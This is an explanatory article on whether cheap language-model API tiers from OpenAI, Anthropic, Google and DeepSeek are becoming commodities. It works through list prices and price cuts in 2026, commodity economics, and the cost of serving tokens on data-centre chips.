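# Are cheap language models becoming a commodity, and what does that mean for frontier labs' product lines?

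## What is a small language model, and when is a product a commodity?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on these models. The three companies also rent their models to other businesses, whose software uses them to answer customers, sort documents or write code. Each company sells a range of models, from cheap and fast to expensive and much more capable. Competition is strongest among the cheap models, where some prices fell by 90% between July and October 2026.

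One explanation is that cheap models are becoming a commodity, like wheat. Buyers stop caring who made the product, and its price falls towards the cost of making it. This is a stronger claim than that prices have fallen, and judging it requires some terms from AI and economics.

### Tokens, parameters and the bill

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens. To answer a request, the model computes a likely next token from all the text so far, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. It computes each token using a fixed set of numbers called parameters, which the maker sets in training by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's predictions on a vast body of text. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. The largest of Google's downloadable Gemma 4 models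 has 31 billion, Analytics Insight reported. Models with more parameters are generally more capable but need more computing for each token.

People mostly use language models through an app, either for free or for a monthly fee. Software uses them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and the provider charges by the token. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a study of this API market, that a firm using an API rents the model and can scale its use up or down without having to train or run a model itself.

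A buyer's bill depends on three prices, each per million tokens. The input price covers the text the buyer sends. The output price covers the text the model writes, usually including its "thinking", the working it writes before the answer. Output costs several times as much as input because a model can read a prompt in a single pass but has to write one token at a time. The cache-read price covers input the provider has already processed and stored, such as the standing instructions a customer-service program sends with every question.

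Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens, $2.50 per million output tokens and $0.03 per million tokens read from cache for its cheap model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The industry writes the first two prices as $0.30/$2.50. Suppose a shop's assistant sends 8,000 tokens of standing instructions with each 500-token question and gets 300 tokens back. Without caching, a thousand requests cost $3.30, of which $2.55 is for input and $0.75 for output. With the instructions cached, they cost $1.14, made up of $0.24 for the instructions, $0.15 for the questions and $0.75 for the answers, plus less than a cent an hour for storage. Two buyers on the same list price can therefore pay very different amounts for the same number of tokens.

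Discounts and surcharges vary between labs. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, a cached token costs a twentieth as much as a fresh one, according to Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), while on Google's Flash-Lite it costs a tenth as much. Since the GPT-5.6 series, OpenAI has also charged a quarter more than the normal input rate for writing text into the cache, under terms it set out in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The low headline price in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Beyond that length, Anthropic charges five times as much per token.

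The cost per task, which is what a buyer finally pays, depends on the price per token, how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says that more capable models often take fewer turns and less thinking to get most tasks right. A model with a higher price per token can therefore cost less per task.

### Why labs sell families

A company that tags a million support emails by topic has easy work in high volume. If a lab offered it only a flagship model, the company would pay for ability it doesn't need and wait longer for each answer. But a lab that sold only a small model would lose programmers, who need a stronger one for harder, lower-volume work such as tracing a fault through a large program. Demirer and colleagues found this split in usage data, where programmers relied on models close to the frontier while much weaker models dominated role-play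 and translation. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their model families as a choice between different balances of intelligence, speed and cost.

In December 2026 the three labs' main text models fell into tiers roughly as follows.

| Lab | Cheap tier | Mid-tier | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
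| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon |

The cheap models are easy to identify. OpenAI's *Models*, a guide for developers, recommends Luna for high-volume work where cost matters. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Haiku much the same role, with classification, extraction and routing as examples. Google had no Flash-Lite model in its Gemini 4 generation, so its cheapest current models came from an older generation.

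The other two columns take some judgement. In OpenAI's model names, the number gives the generation and the word gives the tier. OpenAI updates each tier separately, so its row mixes 6, 6.1 and 6.2. OpenAI called Sol its flagship when it introduced this scheme in June 2026. By November, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described Sol as the "go-to model for everyday work" and placed Astra above it. Anthropic's Fable is more expensive and more capable than Opus, though Opus could be mistaken for the main product because Anthropic tells undecided buyers to start with Opus 5.5.

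Google's Hydrogen belongs in the middle column because Rojas (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*, describes it as the workhorse tier beneath Carbon and the earlier Gemini 4 model Argon, which is still on sale. Neon is harder to place. Google labels it a frontier model, as it does Carbon, but Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, presents it as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Neon seems to fit better in the middle column, though it could reasonably go under the flagships.

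### What "small" means

None of the three labs publishes parameter counts for the models in the table. Google does publish them for Gemma, whose parameters anyone can count after downloading the model, but it gives buyers only descriptions of its closed models. OpenAI announced prices for "three model sizes" in June without giving the sizes. Anthropic calls Haiku 5.5 a small model and supports this by saying that it is cheap and fast.

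In the trade, a "small" model is the least expensive and usually the fastest model in a lab's current family. Haiku and Luna may well also be small in the literal sense of having fewer parameters. But outsiders cannot tell whether a low price comes from fewer parameters, better engineering or the lab's decision to earn less on each token. These explanations have very different implications for whether the product is a commodity.

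What counts as "small" also depends on the date. The names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus indicate relative size. IBM quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as explaining that a sonnet is a medium-sized poem, so Sonnet was the middle model. The order of the names has stayed the same while the models in each tier have become more capable. By Anthropic's account, Haiku 3.5 surpassed Opus 3, the largest model of the previous generation, on many benchmarks (standardised tests of ability). Haiku 4.5 later matched Sonnet 4 at coding. A buyer whose task stays the same can therefore find, a year or so later, that the cheap tier has become good enough for it.

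### Makers, hosts and marketplaces

Every model in the table is closed, meaning buyers can use it only through its maker or partners the maker has chosen. Anthropic, for instance, sells Haiku 5.5 on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Buyers have four places to get the model, but Anthropic decides which of its models each one can offer.

Other makers release open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run within the terms of a licence. Demirer and colleagues, like many people in the field, call these models "open source", a looser term, since makers often don't release the training data. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both Chinese, and Meta, with its Llama family, have released open-weight models. A firm that has the weights can also train the model further on its own material, or use it for distillation, which means training a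 smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Some companies make both open-weight and closed models. Google makes Gemma, which is open-weight, and Gemini, which is closed, and OpenAI released an open-weight model in the summer of 2025.

Because the weights of an open-weight model are free to copy, companies other than its maker can run it. A host is a firm that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them, whether or not it trained them. Together AI, Fireworks and DeepInfra are examples. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 of them offering some of the same models. The number of makers also rose, from 43 to 85, and most of the new ones specialised in open weights. Hosts like Together AI typically run only open models, but in June 2026 OpenAI announced that Cerebras, a maker of unusually fast AI hardware, would serve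 the closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

Marketplaces connect developers to many hosts, and the best known is OpenRouter. Developers can call hundreds of models through its single interface. OpenRouter can send each request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest at that moment, or to a substitute model if the chosen one is down. In 2025 it charged a 5.5% fee on credit purchases. A firm that uses such a service can often try a rival model by changing the model name in its request, instead of building a new connection and learning a new price list.

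In this supply chain, both the hosting of a particular open-weight model and the model itself might become commodities. Twenty hosts with the same weights sell nearly the same product, although they differ in speed, reliability and the length of prompt they accept. But the number of hosts doesn't show whether the model itself is a commodity. Twenty companies could compete the price of running a DeepSeek model down almost to cost while buyers still considered GPT-6 Luna a different product worth paying more for.

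### When is a product a commodity?

In economics, a commodity is a good that buyers treat as the same whoever produced it. An argument that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made in 1883 explains how this affects price. Imagine two sellers with identical products and the same marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit (for a model, of processing one more token or request). Buyers choose the cheaper seller, so if the price is above marginal cost, either seller can capture the whole market by charging slightly less, and the other has to lower its price too. The undercutting stops only at marginal cost, because a further cut would mean a loss on every sale.

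The argument needs each seller to have enough capacity to serve everyone. If computers are scarce, even identical products can sell for more than they cost to run. It also needs buyers who can and do move. Real markets meet these conditions to different degrees, so it is better to ask about them separately:

1. Substitution: do rival products do the buyer's job equally well?
2. Switching: does it cost the buyer little to change supplier?
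3. Margin: is the price close to marginal cost?
4. Pricing power: would a seller that charged more than its rivals lose most of its sales?

A product is a commodity if the answer to all four questions is yes. Wheat is about as close as any product gets. A miller orders wheat by grade, and grain of that grade from any farm makes the same flour. The miller can switch to another supplier next month at no cost. The price stays near what it costs the least efficient farms still in business to grow another tonne, and a farmer who asks 5% above the market price sells nothing.

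Accounting software, by contrast, is not a commodity. Rival packages handle different tax rules and connect to different banks. A business that changes supplier has to move years of records and retrain its staff. Serving one more subscriber costs the vendor almost nothing, yet each subscriber pays a substantial fee. If the vendor raises that fee by a tenth, most customers will complain but stay.

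Many products fall in between. Branded ibuprofen clearly meets the tests of substitution and switching, because it contains the same drug as the supermarket's own tablets and a shopper can easily pick up either one. Yet the branded tablets still sell in quantity at a much higher price, because many shoppers trust the name or never compare. Similarly, two language models can do equally well at a buyer's task without competition pushing the price down to cost.

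Margin and pricing power are connected, and a little algebra shows how. Economists measure a seller's pricing power by elasticity, here written *e*: the percentage of its sales that the seller loses when it raises its own price by 1%. Let *p* be the price, *c* the marginal cost and *q* the quantity sold. Profit is (*p* − *c*)*q*, before fixed costs such as training, and the price that maximises it satisfies

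(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / *e*.

The left side is the share of each dollar of sales left after marginal cost. A seller facing an elasticity of 20 keeps 5 cents of each dollar, and one facing an elasticity of 2 keeps 50. As products become interchangeable, *e* grows without limit and the margin goes to zero, which is Bertrand's result again. The formula assumes a firm that sells one product and maximizes current profit. A lab may charge less than the formula implies to win customers, or more to protect sales of its more expensive models, so the margin alone can be a misleading sign of whether a product is a commodity. For example, a firm that gives its product away as a promotion earns no margin, but that does not make the product a commodity.

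The same formula shows why a falling price is weak evidence of commoditisation. Suppose a lab has no close rivals and faces an elasticity of 5/3. It maximises profit by charging two and a half times its marginal cost, which leaves it 60% of each dollar of revenue after that cost. If a million tokens cost $1.00 to process, it charges $2.50. If better chips and software cut the cost to $0.10, the most profitable price falls to $0.25. The price has fallen 90%, as much as in the biggest cut of 2026, but the lab still keeps 60% of each dollar and its customers are no freer to leave. To distinguish this case from real commoditisation, one has to know what the tokens cost to produce or observe what buyers do when one seller charges more than another.

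## How have the prices of the cheapest models moved?

The price of Anthropic's cheapest model rose for two generations before it fell. Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.25/$1.25 when it came out in March 2024, and Haiku 4.5 cost four times as much in October 2025. OpenAI's cheapest price rose even more steeply between late 2025 and June 2026. Between 30 July and 7 October 2026, both labs' prices fell to $0.10/$0.50. These cuts partly reversed the earlier increases, since Anthropic's new price is 90% below Haiku 4.5's but only 60% below Claude 3 Haiku's.

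### Price rises, then price cuts

Haiku 3.5 launched at $1/$5, and Anthropic lowered it to $0.80/$4 in December 2024 (Willison, *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*). Haiku 4.5 went back to $1/$5. At its launch, Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* compared it with the cheapest models from OpenAI and Google, which then sold for $0.05/$0.40 and $0.075/$0.30. Haiku 4.5 cost 20 times as much per input token as OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. Anthropic had moved the tier upmarket, with each new Haiku more capable than the last. Existing customers could avoid the increases because Anthropic kept selling both older Haikus at their old prices.

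Haiku 5.5 reversed the rise in Haiku prices on 7 October 2026. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, it costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 and 60% less than the first Haiku.

OpenAI's prices had further to fall. Its developer page *GPT-5.6 Luna* places Luna in roughly the tier the company used to call nano. GPT-5 Nano had cost $0.05/$0.40, and GPT-5.4 Nano was listed at $0.20/$1.25 in Willison's April 2026 price table. Luna launched on 26 June at $1/$6, about five times GPT-5.4 Nano's price. On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20/$1.20 (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The steepest cut of the summer therefore left buyers paying almost exactly what GPT-5.4 Nano had cost in the spring. GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September at $0.10/$0.50, which *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) called "jaw-dropping", although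 the input price was still double GPT-5 Nano's.

Google's cheap tier has instead become more expensive. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost $0.075/$0.30 for input/output, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost $0.25/$1.50, and the current Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30/$2.50. Its output price is more than eight times that of the 2.0 model and five times what OpenAI and Anthropic now charge.

DeepSeek raised its prices between OpenAI's two cuts. It launched V4 Flash in April at $0.14/$0.28, the lowest output price of any model in Willison's table. An improved version came out on 31 July at the same price and became the fastest-growing model ever by tokens used, according to TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026). From 16 August DeepSeek charged by time of day. Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reports that the output price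 rose from $0.28 to $1.32 in peak hours and half that at other times. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines the peak as seven hours of each weekday, all within the Beijing working day, so a New York firm that sends its requests in office hours never pays the peak rate, while one in Berlin pays it for most of the morning. V4.1 Flash replaced the model on 10 September and partly reversed the increase. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), by the host Yotta Labs, reports that prices were unchanged after another update on 17 October.

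| Maker | Model | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.25/$1.25 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 3.5 | December 2024 | $0.80/$4 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | $1/$5 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | 7 October 2026 | $0.10/$0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | by October 2025 | $0.05/$0.40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Nano | by April 2026 | $0.20/$1.25 |
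| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June 2026 | $1/$6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July 2026 | $0.20/$1.20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | $0.10/$0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | by October 2025 | $0.075/$0.30 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | by April 2026 | $0.25/$1.50 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | by December 2026 | $0.30/$2.50 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | April 2026 | $0.14/$0.28 |
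| DeepSeek | V4 Flash, off-peak (peak is double) | 16 August 2026 | $0.22/$0.66 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, off-peak (peak is double) | 10 September 2026 | $0.15/$0.60 |

### What the list price leaves out

Haiku 5.5's list prices are 90% lower than Haiku 4.5's, but the saving on the same text is smaller because Anthropic also changed the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the new one makes smaller pieces. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, ran one long prompt through both tokenizers and got about 1.25 times as many tokens from the new one. Suppose a program sends Haiku 4.5 a 50,000-token report and gets back a 2,000-token summary. This costs 6 cents, 5 for the input and 1 for the output. At Willison's ratio, the same report and summary are 62,500 and 2,500 tokens on Haiku 5.5 and cost 0.75 cents, compared with 0.6 cents if the tokenizer had not changed.

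The table below shows what the same job would cost on other models, and what it would cost with a report three times as long. The costs are calculated with nothing in the cache and with Haiku 4.5's token count for the text, which only approximates the counts from other makers' tokenizers.

| Model | 50,000 tokens in | 150,000 tokens in |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 6.0 cents | 16 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.75 cents | 10 cents |
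| GPT-6 Luna | 0.60 cents | 1.6 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.87 cents | 2.4 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 1.7 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.0 cents | 5.0 cents |

At DeepSeek's April price, the shorter job would have cost 0.76 cents, the same as with Haiku 5.5 today. In the last two weeks of August, the job cost 2.5 cents with DeepSeek at peak.

The right-hand column looks so different because Anthropic charges five times as much above 100,000 tokens. The surcharge applies to the whole request, so adding one paragraph can multiply the bill by five. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have the same list price, yet Haiku costs six times as much for the longer report. OpenAI's surcharge on Luna starts only at 272,000 tokens and is smaller, at $0.20/$0.75. Shorter texts also now reach Anthropic's threshold because of the tokenizer, since a text that Haiku 4.5 counted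 as 80,000 tokens is now about 100,000.

How much this matters depends on the length of buyers' prompts. Anthropic said that about 90% of Haiku 4.5 requests were below the threshold and that the average saving is 75% (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*). With 1.25 times the tokens, a short request costs 87.5% less than before and a long one 37.5% less. The 75% average therefore implies that long prompts, about 10% of requests, accounted for about a quarter of spending on Haiku 4.5.

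Thinking, which labs bill as output, can outweigh all of this. Haiku 5.5 lets buyers adjust how much the model thinks but not turn thinking off. Willison tried several settings, asking each time for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. The request cost 0.09 cents at the lowest setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, where the model wrote 67,647 tokens in just over five minutes. A year earlier, a much worse pelican from Haiku 4.5 had cost him 0.76 cents. Depending on the setting, then, Haiku 5.5 cost anywhere from an eighth as much as its predecessor to more than four times as much, though its list price was 90% lower.

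Cache reads have the opposite effect and can reverse the ranking of suppliers. Cached tokens cost $0.01 per million on GPT-6 Luna and $0.003 per million on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash off-peak. If 49,000 of the 50,000 input tokens are cached and the model writes 500 tokens, the request costs 0.084 cents on Luna, before any charge for writing to the cache, and 0.060 cents on V4.1 Flash. The V4.1 Flash cost doubles at peak times, which makes Luna cheaper again.

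Programs that work through a long task step by step make many requests of this kind because they resend the whole conversation at every step. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts cache reads at 96% to 99% of token expenditure when such programs write code. That seems too high as a share of dollars. At Luna's prices, if 98% of tokens are cache reads and the rest are split evenly between new input and output, cache reads make up 62% of the bill. Even if a lab changes only its cache price, these buyers' bills can change substantially.

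### The trend since 2020

Two papers from March 2026 measure how fast prices fall over years, and they answer different questions. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, asks how the list price of a tier changes. Du collected 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to March 2026 and fitted an exponential decline to the input prices in each tier:

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ e^(−λ*t*)

Here *P*₀ is the starting price, *t* is time in years and λ is the rate of decline, so the price halves every ln 2/λ years. This half-life was 1.10 years for economy models, a fall of about 47% a year, and 1.55 years for mid-tier models, a fall of about 36% a year. Flagship prices showed no clear trend, as time accounted for only 3% of the variation in their logged prices.

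Even the economy fit is loose, with time explaining 19% of the variation across 23 observations. The definition of the tiers is a bigger problem. Du counts a model as economy if its input costs less than $0.50 per million tokens, which would put Claude 3 Haiku in that tier and the more expensive Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 in the mid-tier. When the price of a lab's cheapest line rises above the cutoff, the line drops out of the economy sample, so the measured decline looks steeper than the one Anthropic's customers saw. Du also doesn't seem to have applied the definition consistently. The fitted economy curve starts at $1.96, almost four times the tier's ceiling, and the example of a mid-tier trajectory begins with GPT-4 at $30.

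Du fitted the curve before the cuts, so it is still a useful benchmark for 2026 prices. Extended to the end of July, it predicts about $0.20 per million input tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 in June, then cut the price to $0.20. The curve fits loosely, so this match is partly luck, but it makes the launch price look like the anomaly. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 in September, somewhat below the curve's $0.18.

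List prices at the bottom of the market have changed fairly little in two years. Du's records include GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheap model from July 2024, at $0.15 per million input tokens. GPT-6 Luna costs a third less and is a much better model. To capture that improvement, one has to track the price of a fixed level of quality.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what each model cost to run on a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens the model used by the lowest price available at the time, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. A model that generates many tokens can therefore be expensive even if each token is cheap. They then regressed the logarithm of that cost on the model's score and the date. Their main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because they reasoned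 that a careful buyer would ignore the rest.

The cost of achieving a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. It fell by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics and by an estimated 4.7 on a test of repairing software. The software estimate uses only 13 data points, so its confidence interval is wide enough to include no fall at all.

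Prices fell much more slowly for the lowest level of performance. The cost of reaching the highest band of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. A firm whose task has always been easy, such as tagging emails, has seen the slower decline. The large savings went to buyers whose work had until recently needed a frontier model.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of lower costs from that of shrinking margins. Competition among hosts should keep the price of an open-weight model close to cost, so a fall in that price should mostly reflect cheaper computing. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, competition may explain the difference. On the science questions, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year for all models and 4.6 for open-weight ones, so competition could explain only a little of the decline.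 On mathematics the factors were 11.7 and 4.7, so it could explain much more. The approach is clever, but the data can't yet support a firm conclusion. The confidence intervals overlap on both tests, and the method assumes that hosts' margins held steady while the number of hosts was growing fast.

### Lower costs or competition?

OpenAI attributed its 2026 cuts to efficiency. In July it said it was passing on savings from better software, and in September it credited improvements in running and caching the models. Most outsiders put more weight on competition. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) described the July cut in the context of cheaper Chinese rivals and customers worried about their bills. Woolf argues that nobody cuts a price by 80% without outside pressure. He points to OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, where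 Luna at its old price would have done worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

The timing of the July price cut supports Woolf's explanation. Makers of closed models seldom change the price of a model already on sale, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data. OpenAI cut Luna's price from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens five weeks after announcing the model. The efficiency gains that OpenAI quantified would together lower costs by about 30%, and most of the "years of improvements" it also mentioned came before it set the June price. If the new price at least covers the cost of processing, and that cost fell by 30% between the two prices, then a million input tokens cost OpenAI at most $0.29 to process in June, and the $1 price gave it a margin of at least 71%. A profit-maximising seller would choose that margin only if it expected each 1% price increase to reduce sales by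 no more than about 1.4%. OpenAI therefore seems to have set the June price as if Luna had few close rivals, and to have cut it after finding that there were more.

OpenAI may have had a more innocent reason, which is that it expected higher volume to make up for the thinner margin. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that lower prices bring in more use, but the same reasoning would have applied in June.

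DeepSeek's August increase shows that the cheapest models' prices have not only fallen. It made the cheapest prominent rival more expensive than Luna at peak hours, which should have eased the pressure on OpenAI. Demand for computing was outrunning supply, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. That shortage adequately explains the increase. The relief for OpenAI was brief, since V4.1 Flash came out twelve days before GPT-6 Luna.

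V4.1 Flash is also the best evidence that lower costs drove some of the cuts, because DeepSeek described what had changed inside the model. Compared with V4 Flash, it uses fewer parameters to process each token of input, 8 billion against 13 billion, and somewhat more for each token of output. DeepSeek (2026) reported that its cache needs a quarter of the fast memory. Prices fell most where the model's requirements fell most. *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* lists cuts of 57% for cache reads, 32% for fresh input and 9% for output. DeepSeek would have had little reason to cut prices in that pattern if it were only responding to a rival.

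Anthropic's price cut, by contrast, brought Haiku 5.5 to exactly GPT-6 Luna's two prices fifteen days after Luna came out. Anthropic almost certainly chose those prices by looking at OpenAI's, because the two companies have different models and tokenizers and their costs are very unlikely to have led them to identical prices independently. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have afforded those prices a year earlier, since both models are new and may be far cheaper to run than the ones they replaced. The surcharge above 100,000 tokens also suggests that Anthropic was willing to match Luna only on the requests that cost it least.

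## What does a cheap model cost to run, in a data centre and at home?

Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have the same list prices, but whether either lab earns anything on a token depends on what the token costs to produce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish that cost. Open-weight models make an estimate possible, because anyone can run one on a rented chip and measure how much text it produces. A small open-weight model costs a few cents per million tokens on a busy chip. On a nearly idle chip, the same model can cost 36 times as much, which is the main reason a home computer struggles to compete with a data centre.

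### Reading in parallel, writing one token at a time

To process a token, the chip multiplies each of the model's parameters by a number derived from the text and adds the result to a running total. That is about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. This rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which uses the rule to price answers, notes that attention is already a noticeable share of the work when a model with 4 billion parameters writes 1,300 tokens.

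Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second when each parameter takes up two bytes, so the 16 billion operations for one token take 16 microseconds. But the chip also has to fetch the 16 gigabytes of parameters from its memory, which delivers 3.3 terabytes a second. That takes almost 5 milliseconds, 300 times as long as the arithmetic.

Because all the tokens in a prompt are available from the start, the chip can fetch each of the model's parameters once and apply it to thousands of tokens. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each one. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data, therefore limits how fast the model writes.

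The remedy is batching, which means answering many requests at once so that a single pass through the parameters produces one token for each of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, describes the simplest case with a short formula. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *p* the bytes each one takes up, *B* the memory bandwidth, *C* the operations per second and *b* the number of requests in the batch. The chip time per output token is

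*t* = max(*pN* / *bB*, 2*N* / *C*).

The memory term, *pN*/*bB*, shrinks as the batch grows, but the arithmetic term, 2*N*/*C*, stays the same because every user's token needs its own multiplications. Doubling a small batch therefore halves the cost per token. On an H100 the two terms are equal at a batch of about 300 requests, and beyond that a bigger batch only makes everyone wait longer.

Erdil estimates that in practice the chip uses three to five times less of its arithmetic capacity when writing than when reading, so output should cost about three to five times as much as input. OpenAI and Anthropic charge five times as much for output on their cheapest models. Google charges more than eight times as much on Flash-Lite, which is hard to explain by the hardware alone.

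### Sharing the chip

Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) measured the effect of batching on an H200, a chip like the H100 with more and faster memory. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, and the task was to summarise posts of 2,048 tokens in 128 tokens. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, lists the H200 from $2.60 an hour. At that price, and with the cost of reading the posts included, Signal65's measurements give these costs:

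| Requests at once | Tokens/s per request | Tokens/s in total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 | $3.80 |
| 8 | 95 | 760 | $0.95 |
| 32 | 51 | 1,632 | $0.44 |
| 128 | 21 | 2,668 | $0.27 |

Sharing the chip among 128 requests cuts the cost by 93%, but each user gets text at a ninth of the speed. That is still 21 tokens, or about 16 words, a second, which is faster than most people read, so the slowdown hardly matters in a chat but matters a lot for a program that has to finish one step before starting the next. A host can offer more speed by running smaller batches, but it has to charge more for it. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* puts the cost per million tokens, input and output combined, at 3.6 cents when each user gets 50 tokens a second and 13 cents at 200.

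Batching cannot spread every cost across users. The chip keeps a working record of each user's text, called the key-value cache, and re-reads it for every token it writes. Each user has a separate cache, so a larger batch means more caches to read. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters whose cache takes up 360 kilobytes per token of text, or 36 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Reading that cache on an H100 that rents for $2 an hour costs $6.06 per million output tokens, however many users share the chip. DeepSeek-V3 has a far smaller cache, about 60 kilobytes per token, which lowers the cost to about $1.

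Long prompts are expensive to serve, which gives Anthropic some reason to charge more for them on Haiku 5.5. But the cost rises gradually with length, while the price jumps fivefold at token 100,001, so the threshold is a commercial decision.

Many makers of open-weight models also reduce the arithmetic with a design called mixture of experts. They divide most of the model into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token ("A3B" means 3 billion active). A token takes about 6 billion operations, compared with 70 billion if the model used all its parameters. The chip still has to hold all 35 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may use different experts.

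A mixture-of-experts model is cheapest to run for someone with a great deal of traffic, because it needs bigger batches to save money. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so adding users makes the chip read more of the model. Suppose each token uses one expert in sixteen. By Erdil's formula, a batch of *b* tokens needs on average a share 1 − (15/16)^*b* of the experts, which is 6% for one token, 64% for sixteen and 98% for 64. Going from one user to sixteen gives sixteen times the output but takes ten times the reading, so the saving is small. Going from 64 to 256 quadruples the output for almost no extra reading. For the Qwen model, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of around 3,500 requests, instead of 300.

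### The cost of a million tokens

The whole calculation fits in one line:

cost per million tokens = hourly price of the chip × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second at full load × utilisation).

GMI Cloud rents out the H100 chip from $2.00 an hour. With parameters stored in one byte each, the H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough in theory for 333,000 tokens a second from a model with 3 billion active parameters. Utilisation is a chip's actual output as a share of its maximum output. At full utilisation, a million tokens would cost less than a fifth of a cent.

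Real systems come nowhere near this. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier model of nearly the same shape with 30 billion parameters, on a single H100. Each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output. At one byte per parameter, the chip wrote at most 9,271 tokens a second while also reading twice as many. Put into the formula, that is

$2.00 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 9,271 × 1) = $0.060,

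or 6 cents per million output tokens with the prompts included. Patil's own figure is 21 cents, because the chip, rented from Microsoft's cloud, cost $6.98 an hour. The choice of landlord thus changes the cost by a factor of three and a half, more than many engineering improvements do. Precision matters too. At two bytes per parameter the same chip wrote only 5,319 tokens a second, which raises the cost from 6 cents to 10.

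Patil was mainly interested in utilisation, which most public cost calculators ignore or leave the user to guess. The table converts the measurements using a rent of $2 an hour.

| Load on one H100 | Output tokens/s | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request a second | 255 | $2.18 |
| 10 requests a second | 2,400 | $0.23 |
| 50 requests a second | 7,400 | $0.075 |
| Full load | 9,271 | $0.060 |

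At full load, some users wait several seconds for the first word. Fifty requests a second was the heaviest load tested at which 99% of users got their first token within 300 milliseconds and each later token within 50 milliseconds of the one before. The cost at that load, 7.5 cents, is therefore the more realistic minimum for a chat product. Patil switched off caching and some other common ways of reducing computation, so a competent host would have lower costs. But the prompts were short, and longer ones would raise the cost.

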